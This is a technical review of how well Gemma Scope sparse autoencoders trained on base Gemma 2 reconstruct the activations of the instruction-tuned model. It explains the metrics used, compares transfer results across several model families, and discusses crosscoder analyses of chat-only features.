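# Transfer of Gemma Scope sparse autoencoders from base Gemma 2 to the instruction-tuned model

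## Sparse autoencoders and how transfer is measured

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites the internal activity of a language model as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Researchers hope that each direction will stand for something a person can recognise, such as a topic or a grammatical role. In 2024 Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, an open collection of SAEs for its Gemma 2 language models. In the report on that release, *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) found that SAEs trained on a base model also work on its instruction-tuned version, where they add only slightly more loss than SAEs trained for that version.

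A base model is a language model that has only been pretrained, which means trained on a very large body of general text to predict the next token (a word or part of one). An instruction-tuned model starts from the base model's weights and is trained further to follow instructions and hold a conversation. The Gemma Scope report abbreviates the two as PT and IT. Both have the same stack of layers, which communicate through the residual stream, a vector at each token position that every layer reads from and adds to. Lieberum and colleagues call it the bottleneck between earlier and later layers. A single layer typically adds only a small fraction of the whole, so an error in its contribution does little damage, whereas an error in the stream itself affects all later computation.

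Reusing an SAE after tuning would save a lot of money. To build Gemma Scope, DeepMind used more than 20% of the compute that OpenAI had used to train GPT-3, and saved about 20 pebibytes (roughly 20 million gigabytes) of activations to disk. Developers may tune one base model many times, and few groups could afford to train a new suite of SAEs for every version. In the workshop version of their report, Lieberum and colleagues hoped that training the suite once would spare other researchers from repeating the work. The successor suite, for the Gemma 3 models, already relies on a weaker form of reuse. For *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned the base SAEs on responses generated by the instruction-tuned models instead of training new SAEs from scratch. According to Google DeepMind's *Announcing Gemma Scope 2*, every base-model SAE in the suite has a counterpart made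 this way.

Successful reuse would also be evidence about what tuning changes. An SAE's dictionary is fixed after training, so if a dictionary from the base model still reconstructs the tuned model's activations, much of what those activations contain must lie along directions, or combinations of directions, that the base model already used. The strength of this inference depends on what counts as reconstruction, which is defined below.

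### The autoencoder

SAEs are usually motivated by the superposition hypothesis. As *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders* (Rajamanoharan, Conmy et al., 2024) describes it, a model with $n$-dimensional activations encodes far more than $n$ concepts, each as a direction, which is possible because only a few concepts are active on any one input. This would explain why single neurons tend to respond to several unrelated things. An SAE is meant to recover these directions.

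Let $\mathbf{x} \in \mathbb{R}^n$ be an activation vector from the language model. The SAE has $M$ dictionary entries, with $M$ much larger than $n$, and its encoder computes one number for each:

$$\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}) = \text{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}\left(\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}\right), \qquad \text{JumpReLU}_{\boldsymbol{\theta}}(\mathbf{z}) = \mathbf{z} \odot H(\mathbf{z} - \boldsymbol{\theta}).$$

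The numbers inside the bracket, $\mathbf{W}_{\text{enc}}\mathbf{x} + \mathbf{b}_{\text{enc}}$, are the pre-activations. $H$ equals 1 for a positive input and 0 otherwise, $\odot$ multiplies entry by entry, and $\boldsymbol{\theta}$ holds a separate positive threshold for each dictionary entry. A pre-activation above its threshold therefore passes through unchanged, and one below it becomes zero. The decoder starts from a constant vector $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ and adds the dictionary directions $\mathbf{d}_i$, which are the columns of its weight matrix $\mathbf{W}_{\text{dec}}$, in the proportions that the encoder has found:

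$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}) = \mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}} + \sum_{i=1}^{M} f_i\,\mathbf{d}_i.$$

Training minimises the loss

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_{j=1}^{n}\left(x_j - \hat{x}_j\right)^2 + \lambda\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0,$$

where $x_j$ and $\hat{x}_j$ are the entries of the activation and of its reconstruction, and $\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0$ is the number of non-zero entries in $\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})$. The sum is the squared distance between the two vectors and rewards accurate reconstruction, while $\lambda$ is the price of each active entry.

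Earlier SAEs used a plain ReLU, which sets negative numbers to zero, and an L1 penalty on the total size of the activations. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum et al., 2024) explains that the pre-activation for a concept is often slightly above zero when the concept is absent, and a ReLU lets these false positives through. Lowering the encoder bias removes them, but it also subtracts the same amount from every genuine activation. A separate threshold removes the false positives without changing the other activations. The L1 penalty also shrinks genuine activations. For a single concept of true size 1 and a penalty coefficient of 1, the loss is $(1-f)^2 + f$, where $f$ is the SAE's activation. The loss is lowest at $f = 1/2$, which is half the true size. The L0 penalty is the same for large and small activations, so it doesn't shrink them.

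Because the sparsity penalty is a count, it changes in jumps and gives the thresholds no gradient. Rajamanoharan and colleagues instead estimate the gradient of the expected loss from pre-activations close to the threshold. Each threshold settles where the extra reconstruction error from dropping a borderline activation equals, on average, the penalty coefficient $\lambda$. This average is over activations from the model that supplied the training data, so the procedure doesn't guarantee the same balance on a different model. Whether an SAE transfers therefore has to be tested by experiment.

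Lieberum and colleagues call an entry in the SAE's dictionary a latent, and keep the word "feature" for a concept that the language model itself is supposed to represent. Much earlier work used "feature" for both. The distinction matters here because every measure below concerns latents, while the interesting claims about tuning concern features, and the two need not match one to one. For instance, one latent in a narrow SAE often seems to split into several more specialised ones in a wider SAE. Nobody has a list of a model's true features to check a dictionary against, so the field relies on proxy metrics, as *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) points out.

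### What the release contains

The main release of Gemma Scope has more than 400 SAEs with a total of over 30 million latents, many of which probably overlap. There are more than 2,000 SAEs counting the several versions, with different levels of sparsity, for each model, layer and site. A layer of Gemma 2 has an attention part, which moves information between token positions, and an MLP (multilayer perceptron) part, which processes each position separately. DeepMind trained SAEs on the output of each part and on the residual stream after the layer.

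| Model | Sites | Layers | Main widths (latents) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2B base (26 layers) | residual stream, attention, MLP | all | about 16,000 and 66,000 |
| 9B base (42 layers) | residual stream, attention, MLP | all | about 16,000 and 131,000 |
| 27B base (46 layers) | residual stream | 10, 22, 34 | about 131,000 |
| 9B instruction-tuned (42 layers) | residual stream | 9, 20, 31 | about 16,000 and 131,000 |

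At a few layers of the 2B and 9B base models there are further residual-stream SAEs, with up to about a million latents.

The last row of the table, included for comparison, covers the few SAEs in the release that were trained on the instruction-tuned 9B model. They have the same two widths as the main 9B base suite, and at each width they were trained on the same number of tokens as their base counterparts (4 billion for the narrow SAEs and 8 billion for the wide ones), which makes them a reasonably fair baseline. But the release has no instruction-tuned SAEs for the 2B or 27B models, for attention or MLP outputs, or for the other 39 layers of the 9B model. In those cases, one can still measure how well a base SAE reconstructs the tuned model's activations, but the release has no baseline for the result.

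### L0, and why larger activations raise it

Sparsity is the simplest of the three quantities in the test. L0 is the average number of latents active per token:

$$\text{L0} = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\|\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x})\|_0.$$

L0 counts all active latents equally, whether they barely clear their thresholds or exceed them by a wide margin, and it does not measure whether the right latents are active. The same SAE can also have a different L0 on a different model, which complicates the use of L0 for studying transfer.

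For example, suppose an SAE has four latents, each with a threshold of 0.5 and no encoder bias, and an activation vector produces the pre-activations 0.4, 1.5, −0.3 and 0.9, so that two latents are active. If tuning makes the vector 1.3 times as long without changing its direction, the pre-activations become 0.52, 1.95, −0.39 and 1.17. Three latents are now active, so L0 has risen by half even though no new concept has appeared.

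When training Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues divided all activations by a constant, chosen to bring their mean squared norm to 1. After training, they multiplied the thresholds and biases by the same constant so that users could feed in raw activations. The fixed thresholds of a base SAE therefore reflect the size of the base model's activations. When the team rescaled the tuned model's activations to match the base model's average norm, L0 fell, but the trade-off between sparsity and accuracy became very slightly worse.

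A fair comparison of two SAEs' errors on the tuned model therefore has to hold L0 fixed. An SAE that uses more latents usually reconstructs better, so a base SAE might otherwise match the other only because more of its latents fire. This can be done by plotting error against L0 for SAEs with a range of $\lambda$ values in each family, then comparing the two curves at the same L0.

### Two measures of error

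The fraction of variance unexplained (FVU) is the reconstruction error divided by the error of always guessing the mean activation $\bar{\mathbf{x}}$:

$$\text{FVU} = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}(\mathbf{f}(\mathbf{x}))\|_2^2}{\mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\,\|\mathbf{x} - \bar{\mathbf{x}}\|_2^2}.$$

A perfect SAE has an FVU of 0, and one that does no better than predicting the mean has an FVU of 1. Dividing by the variance is necessary because raw squared error depends on the scale of the activations, which *When Pruning Meets Interpretability* (2026) notes tends to grow in later layers. But the variance also depends on the model and the text, so FVUs from the base and tuned models are not strictly comparable. Two SAEs tested on the same activations share a denominator, so their FVUs can be compared directly.

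FVU doesn't measure how much a reconstruction error changes what the model does. It treats all directions alike, although later layers may depend heavily on some and hardly at all on others. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) warn that an SAE with imperfect reconstruction may miss the features that matter most for behaviour. They also point out that an infinitely wide SAE with one active latent per token could reconstruct everything perfectly by having a latent for every possible vector, yet would have found no structure. In Gemma Scope, FVU is roughly comparable for the residual stream, attention outputs and MLP outputs, but reconstruction errors in the residual stream consistently do more damage to the model's predictions.

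Delta loss measures that damage. One splices the SAE into the model, which means replacing the activation at some layer by the SAE's reconstruction and letting the model run on, and then sees how much worse the model becomes at predicting the next token. Write $CE(\phi)$ for the model's average cross-entropy loss (the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came next) when the function $\phi$ acts on the activation, and $\text{Id}$ for the function that leaves the activation as it is. Then

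$$\Delta\mathcal{L} = CE(\hat{\mathbf{x}} \circ \mathbf{f}) - CE(\text{Id}).$$

Many papers convert delta loss into a score called loss recovered, on which 100% is a perfect reconstruction and 0% is the result of replacing the activation with zeros. Gao and colleagues object that zeroing the residual stream damages the model so much that even a poor SAE scores well. Their largest SAE, with 16 million latents, recovered 98.2% of the loss in GPT-4 by this measure, but with the SAE in place, GPT-4 predicted text only about as well as a model trained with a tenth of its compute. For Gemma Scope, Lieberum and colleagues avoid the zero baseline by using delta loss itself as their primary metric.

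Delta loss misses some errors. An error that doesn't change the probability of the token that actually comes next has no effect on delta loss, however large the error is, and the probabilities of all other tokens affect it only indirectly. (KL divergence instead compares the whole output distribution before and after splicing.) Delta loss is also an average, so rare failures barely change it. If an SAE lacks a feature that the model needs on one token in 10,000, and the loss on each such token rises by 1.0, delta loss rises by 0.0001, too little to notice on a graph. Delta loss can even be negative, since a tuned model is not always the best available predictor of the text it is given. Lieberum and colleagues saw this on user prompts, which instruction tuning does not train a model to predict.

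Transfer is measured by the difference between two delta losses. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that the tuned model has a loss of 2.00 on some text. The loss rises to 2.10 with the base SAE spliced in, and to 2.08 with an SAE trained on the tuned model itself at the same L0. The base SAE's delta loss is 0.10, but 0.08 of that comes from using an SAE of this size and sparsity at all, since the SAE trained on the tuned model adds that much too. The failure of transfer accounts for the remaining 0.02.

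The delta loss of 0.10 still needs to be reported along with the gap, because a gap of 0.02 between delta losses of 0.90 and 0.88 would show only that two bad SAEs are about equally bad. A small gap also doesn't establish that the base dictionary is complete, because the SAE it is compared with has its own limits. If neither SAE has a latent for some concept that tuning introduced, the resulting loss is included in both delta losses and cancels out when one is subtracted from the other.

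## Reconstruction tests on Gemma 2 and other models

Lieberum and colleagues followed up a July 2024 experiment by a small group of researchers, two of whom also worked on Gemma Scope. For each of three models (Mistral-7B, Qwen 1.5 0.5B and the first-generation Gemma 2B), the group had trained one SAE on the base version and one on the chat version, both at a middle layer of the residual stream. The group trained all the SAEs on text from the Pile, a large open collection of documents, then tested each one on the other version of its model.

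On Mistral and Qwen, the base SAE did nearly as well as the chat SAE when spliced into the chat model, though on Mistral it needed a higher L0, which made the comparison somewhat favorable to it. For this result and most other measurements, the researchers excluded tokens whose activations had a norm far above the rest. These made up fewer than 1% of activations and occurred mostly at the special token that opens a text and, in Mistral, at line breaks. An SAE from the other version of the model reconstructed them very poorly, and the errors spread because later positions read from them. Fine-tuning the Mistral base SAE on 5 million more tokens fixed this, making it about as good as a chat SAE trained from scratch on 800 million, with no tokens excluded.

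The SAEs did not transfer between the base and chat versions of Gemma 2B, probably because the weights of the two versions differ far more than is usual for such a pair. This was the only earlier result from the Gemma family when DeepMind ran the test on Gemma 2.

### The Gemma Scope test

Lieberum and colleagues first trained SAEs on the instruction-tuned 9B model (IT SAEs). They used the same pretraining documents as for the base SAEs, but put the markers that open a user's turn before each document and the markers that open the model's reply after it, so the tuned model read each document as if a user had sent it. The IT SAEs learned to reconstruct the activations at all positions except the markers before the document, which are the same every time and whose activations have a much larger norm than those of other tokens.

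For the test, the team had the tuned model write 1,024 responses (rollouts) to a random sample of the supervised fine-tuning data for Gemini 1.0 Ultra, an earlier Google model. They reconstructed the activations on these rollouts with base SAEs and with IT SAEs, and compared delta loss and FVU across a range of L0 values.

They sampled the rollouts at temperature 1.0, so each token was a random draw from the model's own probabilities, neither sharpened nor flattened. This gives delta loss a property that it lacks on other text. Let $p$ be the tuned model's distribution over the next token, and $q$ its distribution with the SAE spliced in. Because the token $y$ comes from $p$, the expected rise in loss at that position is

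$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log p(y) - \log q(y)\right] = D_{\text{KL}}(p \,\|\, q) \geq 0,$$

which is the KL divergence between the two distributions. On rollouts, then, delta loss averages the change in the model's whole output distribution, and any change raises it.

By this measure, the base SAEs did almost as well as the IT SAEs. Lieberum and colleagues plotted the results as curves but did not quantify the gap. The comparison covers only the three layers that have IT SAEs.

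The base SAEs did less well on FVU, where the gap between the two families was larger than for delta loss. Lieberum and colleagues call the base SAEs' reconstructions "somewhat faithful". They speculate that tuning mostly re-weights features the base model already had, and also adds some chat-specific features with less influence on next-token prediction. A base SAE would miss the new features, which would raise its FVU but hardly affect its delta loss.

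This explanation fits the curves, but so would others. Suppose tuning added one fixed vector to every activation and did nothing else. The base SAE's constant term $\mathbf{b}_{\text{dec}}$ would be wrong, and its FVU would probably rise. If later layers made little use of that direction, delta loss would barely change. The two measures would diverge in the same way, even though the model had gained no new concept.

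On ordinary responses, the base SAEs' errors harm the tuned model's predictions only slightly more than the IT SAEs' errors do. This may not hold for unusual requests, because delta loss can hide rare failures. Lieberum and colleagues propose further tests on multi-turn conversations and targeted rollouts.

Splicing in a base SAE sometimes lowered the tuned model's loss on users' prompts, since tuning doesn't train the model to predict what users write. The inequality above doesn't apply to prompts because their tokens don't come from $p$, so a distorted model can predict them better than the original does. Perhaps the base SAE reverses some of the effect of tuning, since its directions come from a model trained to predict all kinds of text. A negative delta loss on prompts shows that the tuned model's loss is a poor baseline for that text, not that the SAE transfers unusually well.

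A simple difference in activation norm doesn't explain the gap in FVU. Rescaling the tuned model's activations lowered L0, which implies that tuning had increased their average norm, but rescaling did not improve the trade-off between L0 and FVU on rollouts.

### The 2B model

For Gemma 2 2B, which has no IT SAEs for comparison, Lieberum and colleagues report only that the base SAEs transfer well, as measured by FVU on user prompts.

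In *Applying Sparse Autoencoders to Unlearn Knowledge in Language Models*, Farrell, Lau and Conmy (2024) set out to remove dangerous biological knowledge from the instruction-tuned Gemma 2. Only SAEs trained on the base model were available, so they checked whether these would work on the tuned model. Over 409,000 tokens of OpenWebText, a collection of web pages, splicing in the SAE increased the base model's loss by 0.8631 and the tuned model's by 0.8860, a difference of 0.0229, or 2.7%.

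This result is weaker than it looks because the SAE introduces such a large error in both models. An added loss of 0.86 reduces the geometric mean probability of the correct token to about 42% of its original value. An error that large may hide many of the differences between the models. The SAE was probably the one Farrell and colleagues used in their main experiments, at layer 3 with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of about 59, although the layer isn't given in the appendix with the loss figures. One possible cause of the error is the special token at the start of a text. Gemma Scope's SAEs were not trained on it, and a bad reconstruction there can spoil predictions at every later position.

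Farrell and colleagues also compared one SAE on two models, whereas the 9B test compared two SAEs on one model. They found that the base SAE degrades both versions of the 2B model about equally on web text, but their comparison can't measure how much better an SAE trained on the tuned version would have been.

### Web documents and real chats

The IT SAEs in the 9B test may have been easy to match. They were trained on pretraining documents placed in the user's turn and never on responses, yet the test used responses. If tuning created features that are active mainly while the model is answering, the IT SAEs had little chance to learn them. Both families would then lack the same latents, and the comparison would make the base SAEs look better than they are. The July 2024 experiment gave a hint of this. On responses from the Mistral chat model, the base and chat SAEs performed similarly, but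 both reconstructed worse than they had on the Pile, which both were trained on.

A stricter comparison needs SAEs trained on chats. In *Feature Drift*, Galichin, Korznikov and colleagues (2026) trained them for six models: Gemma 2 2B and 9B, Llama 3.2 3B, Llama 3.1 8B, and Qwen2.5 3B and 7B. They trained SAEs at three depths in each model, roughly 35%, 55% and 75% of the way through. The SAEs keep the 100 strongest latents on every token, so L0 is the same in every condition and activations with larger norms can't raise it. The pretraining text came from SlimPajama, a cleaned web dataset, and the chats from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a set of real conversations with chatbots.

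| SAE trained on | Activations from | Text | FVU |
|---|---|---|---|
| base model, pretraining text | base model | pretraining text | starting point |
| base model, pretraining text | base model | chats | about 5% higher |
| base model, pretraining text | chat model | chats | a further 2–3% higher |
| chat model, chats | chat model | chats | the base SAE is about 9% worse than this |

Galichin and colleagues do not specify whether these are percentage points or relative changes. If a chat SAE had an FVU of 0.20, a base SAE would have an FVU of 0.29 if it were 9 percentage points worse, but about 0.22 if it were 9% worse in relative terms. The figures of 5% and 2–3% add up to the stated total of 7–8% on either reading, so adding them doesn't resolve the ambiguity.

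On either reading, the base SAE loses more accuracy from the change of text than from the change of model, and most of the loss would occur on chats even without tuning. Part of the apparent transfer failure is therefore a failure to generalise from web pages to conversations. The exact split may depend on the order in which the text and model are changed, since the comparison doesn't include the chat model on pretraining text. Qwen2.5 fits the same account. Its base SAEs lost very little in any condition, which Galichin and colleagues attribute to the large amount of conversation in the base models' training data.

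The chat SAEs did better everywhere despite training on 0.5 billion tokens, compared with 2 billion for the base SAEs, so the gap would probably have been wider than 9% with equal training. Galichin and colleagues read their results as support for feature drift, the hypothesis that tuning changes when existing features activate rather than creating new ones.

Galichin and colleagues report their transfer results only as FVUs. These confirm Lieberum and colleagues' finding that a base SAE reconstructs a tuned model's activations noticeably worse than an SAE trained for that model. Without delta loss figures, it remains open whether Gemma Scope's base SAEs would still nearly match IT SAEs on delta loss if the IT SAEs were trained on chats. Testing this would require training two IT SAEs that differ only in their training text and splicing both into the tuned model.

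*Llama Scope* (He, Shu and colleagues, 2024) measured delta loss on real chats at every layer. The researchers trained SAEs on the base version of Llama 3.1 8B and tested 64 of them, two for each of its 32 layers, on the instruction-tuned version with 4,000 WildChat conversations. Outside the last layer, they saw no significant rise in delta loss or L0. At layer 15, the wider SAE added 0.162 to the base model's loss and 0.090 to the tuned model's.

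The chat task may be more robust to the SAE's errors, as He and colleagues suggest, so the result does not show that the SAE suits the tuned model better. The two figures also come from different text, held-out pretraining data for the base model and conversations for the tuned one, so the effect of the text can't be separated from the effect of the model. He and colleagues trained no SAEs on the tuned model, so they had none to compare the base model's SAE against. Their test does extend the evidence to many more layers than the three in the Gemma Scope comparison.

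### Where transfer fails

Transfer failed again on first-generation Gemma 2B in a later experiment, by a larger margin. The researchers applied a base SAE to a version of the model that had been tuned first to follow instructions and then to write Python code. The SAE added 0.51 to the base model's loss and 4.21 to the code model's. Its FVU on the code model was about 11, while always guessing the mean would give an FVU of 1.

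In the same experiment, an SAE from base Mistral-7B transferred well to a version tuned for mathematics. The added loss rose only from 0.15 to 0.16, while the FVU rose from 0.32 to 0.42, so tuning again harmed the reconstruction much more than the predictions. On the same text, the average cosine similarity between base and tuned activations (1 for identical directions, 0 for perpendicular ones) was 0.96 for Mistral and 0.67 for Gemma, where the transfer failed. With only two pairs of models, using this similarity to predict failure is just a rule of thumb, but it takes little compute to check before relying on a base model's SAE.

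Transfer is also weaker at the end of the network. He and colleagues found their only exception at the last layer of Llama, just before the model turns its activations into predictions, and did not investigate it. In *DLM-Scope*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) report a similar result for Dream-7B, a diffusion language model, which starts from masked tokens and fills them in over several steps instead of writing from left to right. They trained SAEs with identical settings on its base and instruction-tuned versions, at six layers, and spliced both kinds into the tuned version. The two had almost the same effect on the loss at layers 1, 5, 10, 14 and 23. At layer 27, the deepest they tested, the base SAE did worse, and much worse on the tuned model's own responses.

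Tuning acts on the model's outputs, so the layers nearest the output plausibly change most. The Gemma Scope comparison could not have detected this because its deepest IT SAE is about three quarters of the way through the model, as are the deepest SAEs of Galichin and colleagues. Base SAEs are available for the last quarter of Gemma 2 9B, but the evidence that they work on the tuned model is indirect.

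Wang and colleagues also spliced both kinds of SAE into the base version of Dream. In the early layers, most clearly at layer 1, the two differed in how accurately they reconstructed the activations but had very similar effects on the loss. Lieberum and colleagues had hypothesized that their own mismatch between FVU and delta loss arose because instruction tuning created new features that the SAEs missed. A base model has no features from instruction tuning, so such a mismatch can arise without them. This result comes from an early layer of a different architecture and doesn't refute the hypothesis for Gemma, but it shows that the mismatch alone is weak evidence that tuning has created new features.

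### Starting from the base dictionary

Gemma Scope 2, released in December 2025, includes IT SAEs made by fine-tuning base SAEs on the instruction-tuned models' own responses. McDougall and colleagues took the user prompts from two open datasets, OpenAssistant and LMSYS-Chat-1M. Unlike the SAEs in the first release, these IT SAEs were therefore trained on the kind of text people will use them on.

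McDougall and colleagues give three reasons for starting from the base SAE: training converges faster, sparsity is more stable, and researchers can compare the new SAE directly with the base one. They add that such transfer preserves the latents' interpretability, citing the July 2024 experiment. That experiment measured only reconstruction and sparsity, and its write-up lists the lack of an interpretability check as a limitation.

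The Gemma Scope 2 paper doesn't include a test of the base SAEs on the tuned models, so it doesn't show how much fine-tuning improved the SAEs. Anyone who ran that test with the released SAEs would also have to account for their common origin. An SAE that starts as a copy of a base SAE may keep most of its directions because they were already good enough, even where training from scratch would have found different ones.

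## Comparing individual features before and after tuning

A low reconstruction error does not show how many features tuning has created, partly because FVU, like delta loss, is an average, which a rare feature barely changes. Suppose tuning adds a feature that is active on 1% of tokens and accounts for 10% of the variance on those tokens. Missing it entirely would raise an SAE's FVU by about 0.01 × 0.10 = 0.001, or 0.1 percentage points. Missing twenty such features would raise it by about 2 points.

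An SAE will also rarely miss a new feature entirely. A dictionary with many more entries than the model has dimensions can usually approximate a new direction by combining old ones. Suppose the new direction lies midway between two perpendicular dictionary directions, and the encoder uses those same two directions. When the feature is active with strength 1, both latents have a pre-activation of about 0.71. If both clear their thresholds, their combined output reproduces the new direction exactly, with two active latents instead of one. Neither FVU nor delta loss distinguishes this from two old concepts happening to occur together.

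Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, found that SAEs can explain most of the variance in activations while recovering few of the underlying features. They built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions, with about 20 active at a time, and trained SAEs on them with 3,200 latents and an L0 of 20. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four types of SAE explained about 71% of the variance, but three of them, including the JumpReLU type used in Gemma Scope, recovered only 7–9% of the features, almost all of them frequent ones. The best type, TopK, which keeps a fixed number of the strongest latents on each input, recovered 43%. The team also trained SAEs on Gemma 2 2B while holding some parts of the SAEs at or near random values. These explained 79% of the variance, compared with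 85% for fully trained SAEs.

The artificial features pointed in random directions, and a language model's features probably don't, so the recovery rates may be different for a language model. But if an SAE can reconstruct activations this well without most of the features that produced them, then a base SAE reconstructing a tuned model's activations well doesn't show that the tuned model has only the base model's features.

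### Why two dictionaries are hard to compare

If one instead trains a separate SAE on each model, a latent found only in the tuned model's SAE may not come from tuning, because SAEs trained on the same model also learn different latents. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained SAEs on the same activations in the same order and changed only the random seed that sets the initial weights. They paired the latents of two SAEs one to one, and counted a pair as shared if its encoder directions and its decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. Only 30% of latents were shared between SAEs with 131,000 latents on an MLP of Llama 3 8B, compared with 42% for smaller SAEs on the much smaller Pythia 160M. Many of the unmatched latents had clear interpretations, so a researcher could easily mistake one for a product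 of tuning.

Paulo and Belrose found more overlap between SAEs trained with an L1 penalty than between TopK SAEs, and less overlap in larger dictionaries. Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026), in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*, trained 96 TopK SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a latent had a match in another SAE about 75% of the time on average. Latents that almost never reappeared were active on only 0.18% of tokens, and removing them barely changed the explained variance. As a group, though, they spanned much the same subspace in every SAE. The SAEs had apparently split that subspace into different directions, so a latent without a match does not necessarily represent a feature that the other model lacks.

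Counting matching latents in Gemma Scope's base and IT SAEs could overstate what the two models have in common. DeepMind told Paulo and Belrose that it had initialised every SAE in the collection with the same seed, so the base and IT SAEs may resemble each other partly because they started from the same random weights.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder removes the need for matching by learning one dictionary for both models. Researchers at Anthropic introduced this use of it in 2024. It takes the activations of the base and chat models on the same token, $\mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}$ and $\mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}}$, and computes a single activation for each latent $j$:

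$$f_j = \text{ReLU}\left(\mathbf{e}_j^{\text{base}} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}} + \mathbf{e}_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot \mathbf{x}^{\text{chat}} + b_j\right).$$

The decoder has a separate direction for each model:

$$\hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{base}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{base}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}}^{\text{chat}} = \mathbf{b}^{\text{chat}} + \sum_j f_j\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}.$$

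If a latent helps reconstruct only the chat model, its base direction should shrink towards zero. Such latents look like concepts that tuning introduced.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) tested this reading on the base and instruction-tuned versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They trained crosscoders with 73,728 latents at layer 13, the middle of the model, using a mixture of web pages and chats. They called a latent chat-only if its base direction was at most a fifth as long as its chat direction, base-only in the reverse case, and shared if the shorter direction was at least four fifths as long as the other.

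With the usual L1 penalty, the crosscoder produced 3,176 chat-only latents, about 4% of the dictionary. Most were spurious, for two reasons that follow from the penalty. For each latent, the penalty is proportional to $f_j\left(\|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$.

Minder and colleagues call one of them complete shrinkage. Suppose a concept has size 1 in the chat model and 0.4 in the base model, and the latent's activation and the penalty coefficient are both 1. The penalty halves the length of the chat direction to 0.5, as it did the activation in the earlier L1 example. The length $b$ of the base direction minimises $(0.4-b)^2 + b$, which is lowest at $b = 0$ because a length cannot be negative. The latent therefore looks chat-only, although the base model has the concept at 40% of its strength in the chat model, and the base model's share of the concept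 becomes part of the reconstruction error.

The other artefact, latent decoupling, occurs when the crosscoder represents a shared concept twice, with a chat-only latent for the chat model and one or more other latents for the base model. In the simplest case, one shared latent with activation $\alpha$ incurs a penalty of $\alpha\left(\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\| + \|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|\right)$. Two single-model latents with the same activation incur the same total penalty, $\alpha\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{base}}\| + \alpha\|\mathbf{d}^{\text{chat}}\|$, so training does not favour the shared latent.

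To detect both artefacts, Minder and colleagues developed a check called latent scaling. For each chat-only latent they find the multiple of its chat direction that best fits the base model's activations,

$$\beta_j^{\text{base}} = \underset{\beta}{\text{argmin}} \sum_i \left\|\beta f_j(x_i)\,\mathbf{d}_j^{\text{chat}} - \mathbf{x}^{\text{base}}(x_i)\right\|^2,$$

where $x_i$ is the $i$-th input. They compute $\beta_j^{\text{chat}}$ in the same way and take the ratio $\nu_j = \beta_j^{\text{base}} / \beta_j^{\text{chat}}$. A ratio near 0 means that the base model lacks the latent's direction on the tokens where the latent is active, and a ratio near 1 means that both models have it equally. Fitting the crosscoder's reconstruction error instead of the full activations reveals shrinkage, and fitting its reconstruction reveals decoupling.

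They also trained a crosscoder with BatchTopK, which has no L1 penalty and keeps only the strongest latents across a batch of inputs, up to a fixed average number per token. Because this limits the number of active latents, representing a shared concept twice takes two of the available places instead of one.

| Gemma 2 2B, layer 13 | L1 | BatchTopK |
|---|---|---|
| Base-only latents | 1,437 | 5 |
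| Shared latents | 53,569 | 62,373 |
| Chat-only latents | 3,176 | 134 |
| Chat-only latents with a ratio above 0.6 | 2,132 (67.1%) | 1 (0.7%) |

The surviving latents are plausible products of chat training. Several relate to refusal. Others activate when the user says something false, asks about the model's own experiences, requests a summary, or wants an answer of a certain length.

The figure of 134 depends on the cut-off and on a method that favours shared latents, so it does not show that tuning gave Gemma 134 new concepts. The BatchTopK crosscoder has 301 latents with ratios below 0.2 and 2,035 with ratios below 0.6. The method favours shared latents because it adds up the reduction in error across both models. A latent that lowers the error by 0.6 in each model, or 1.2 in total, is chosen over one that lowers it by 1.0 in the chat model alone. When Minder and colleagues selected latents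 separately for each model, they found more chat-only latents but also more decoupling, and the number that passed the check did not increase.

### How much of the difference the latents carry

A crosscoder can only classify what it reconstructs, so Minder and colleagues tested how much it captures. They took the base model's layer-13 activations on 512 chats and replaced the crosscoder's base reconstruction with its chat reconstruction, leaving the base model's reconstruction error in place. They then ran the altered activations through the remaining layers of the chat model and measured the KL divergence between the resulting predictions and the chat model's normal ones. The replacement reduced the divergence by 59% over full responses and by 78% over nine tokens near the start, where the two models differ most. The L1 and BatchTopK crosscoders did almost equally well.

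The researchers ranked the BatchTopK latents by how strongly they leaned towards the chat model and took the top 3,176, to match the size of the L1 set. The upper half, about 2% of the dictionary, reduced the early divergence by 50%, while the lower half reduced it by only 6%.

The reverse swap is less encouraging. When the researchers kept the base reconstruction and inserted the chat model's reconstruction error, the divergence over full responses fell slightly more than it had with the chat reconstruction, though near the start of a response it fell much less. (The two reductions can total more than 100% because their effects on the divergence don't simply add.) Over a full response, then, the 13% of variance in the chat model's activations that the BatchTopK crosscoder left unexplained held at least as much information about how the two models differ as the 87% it explained. Any new features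 in that 13% are missing from the table above.

### New features or old ones in new places

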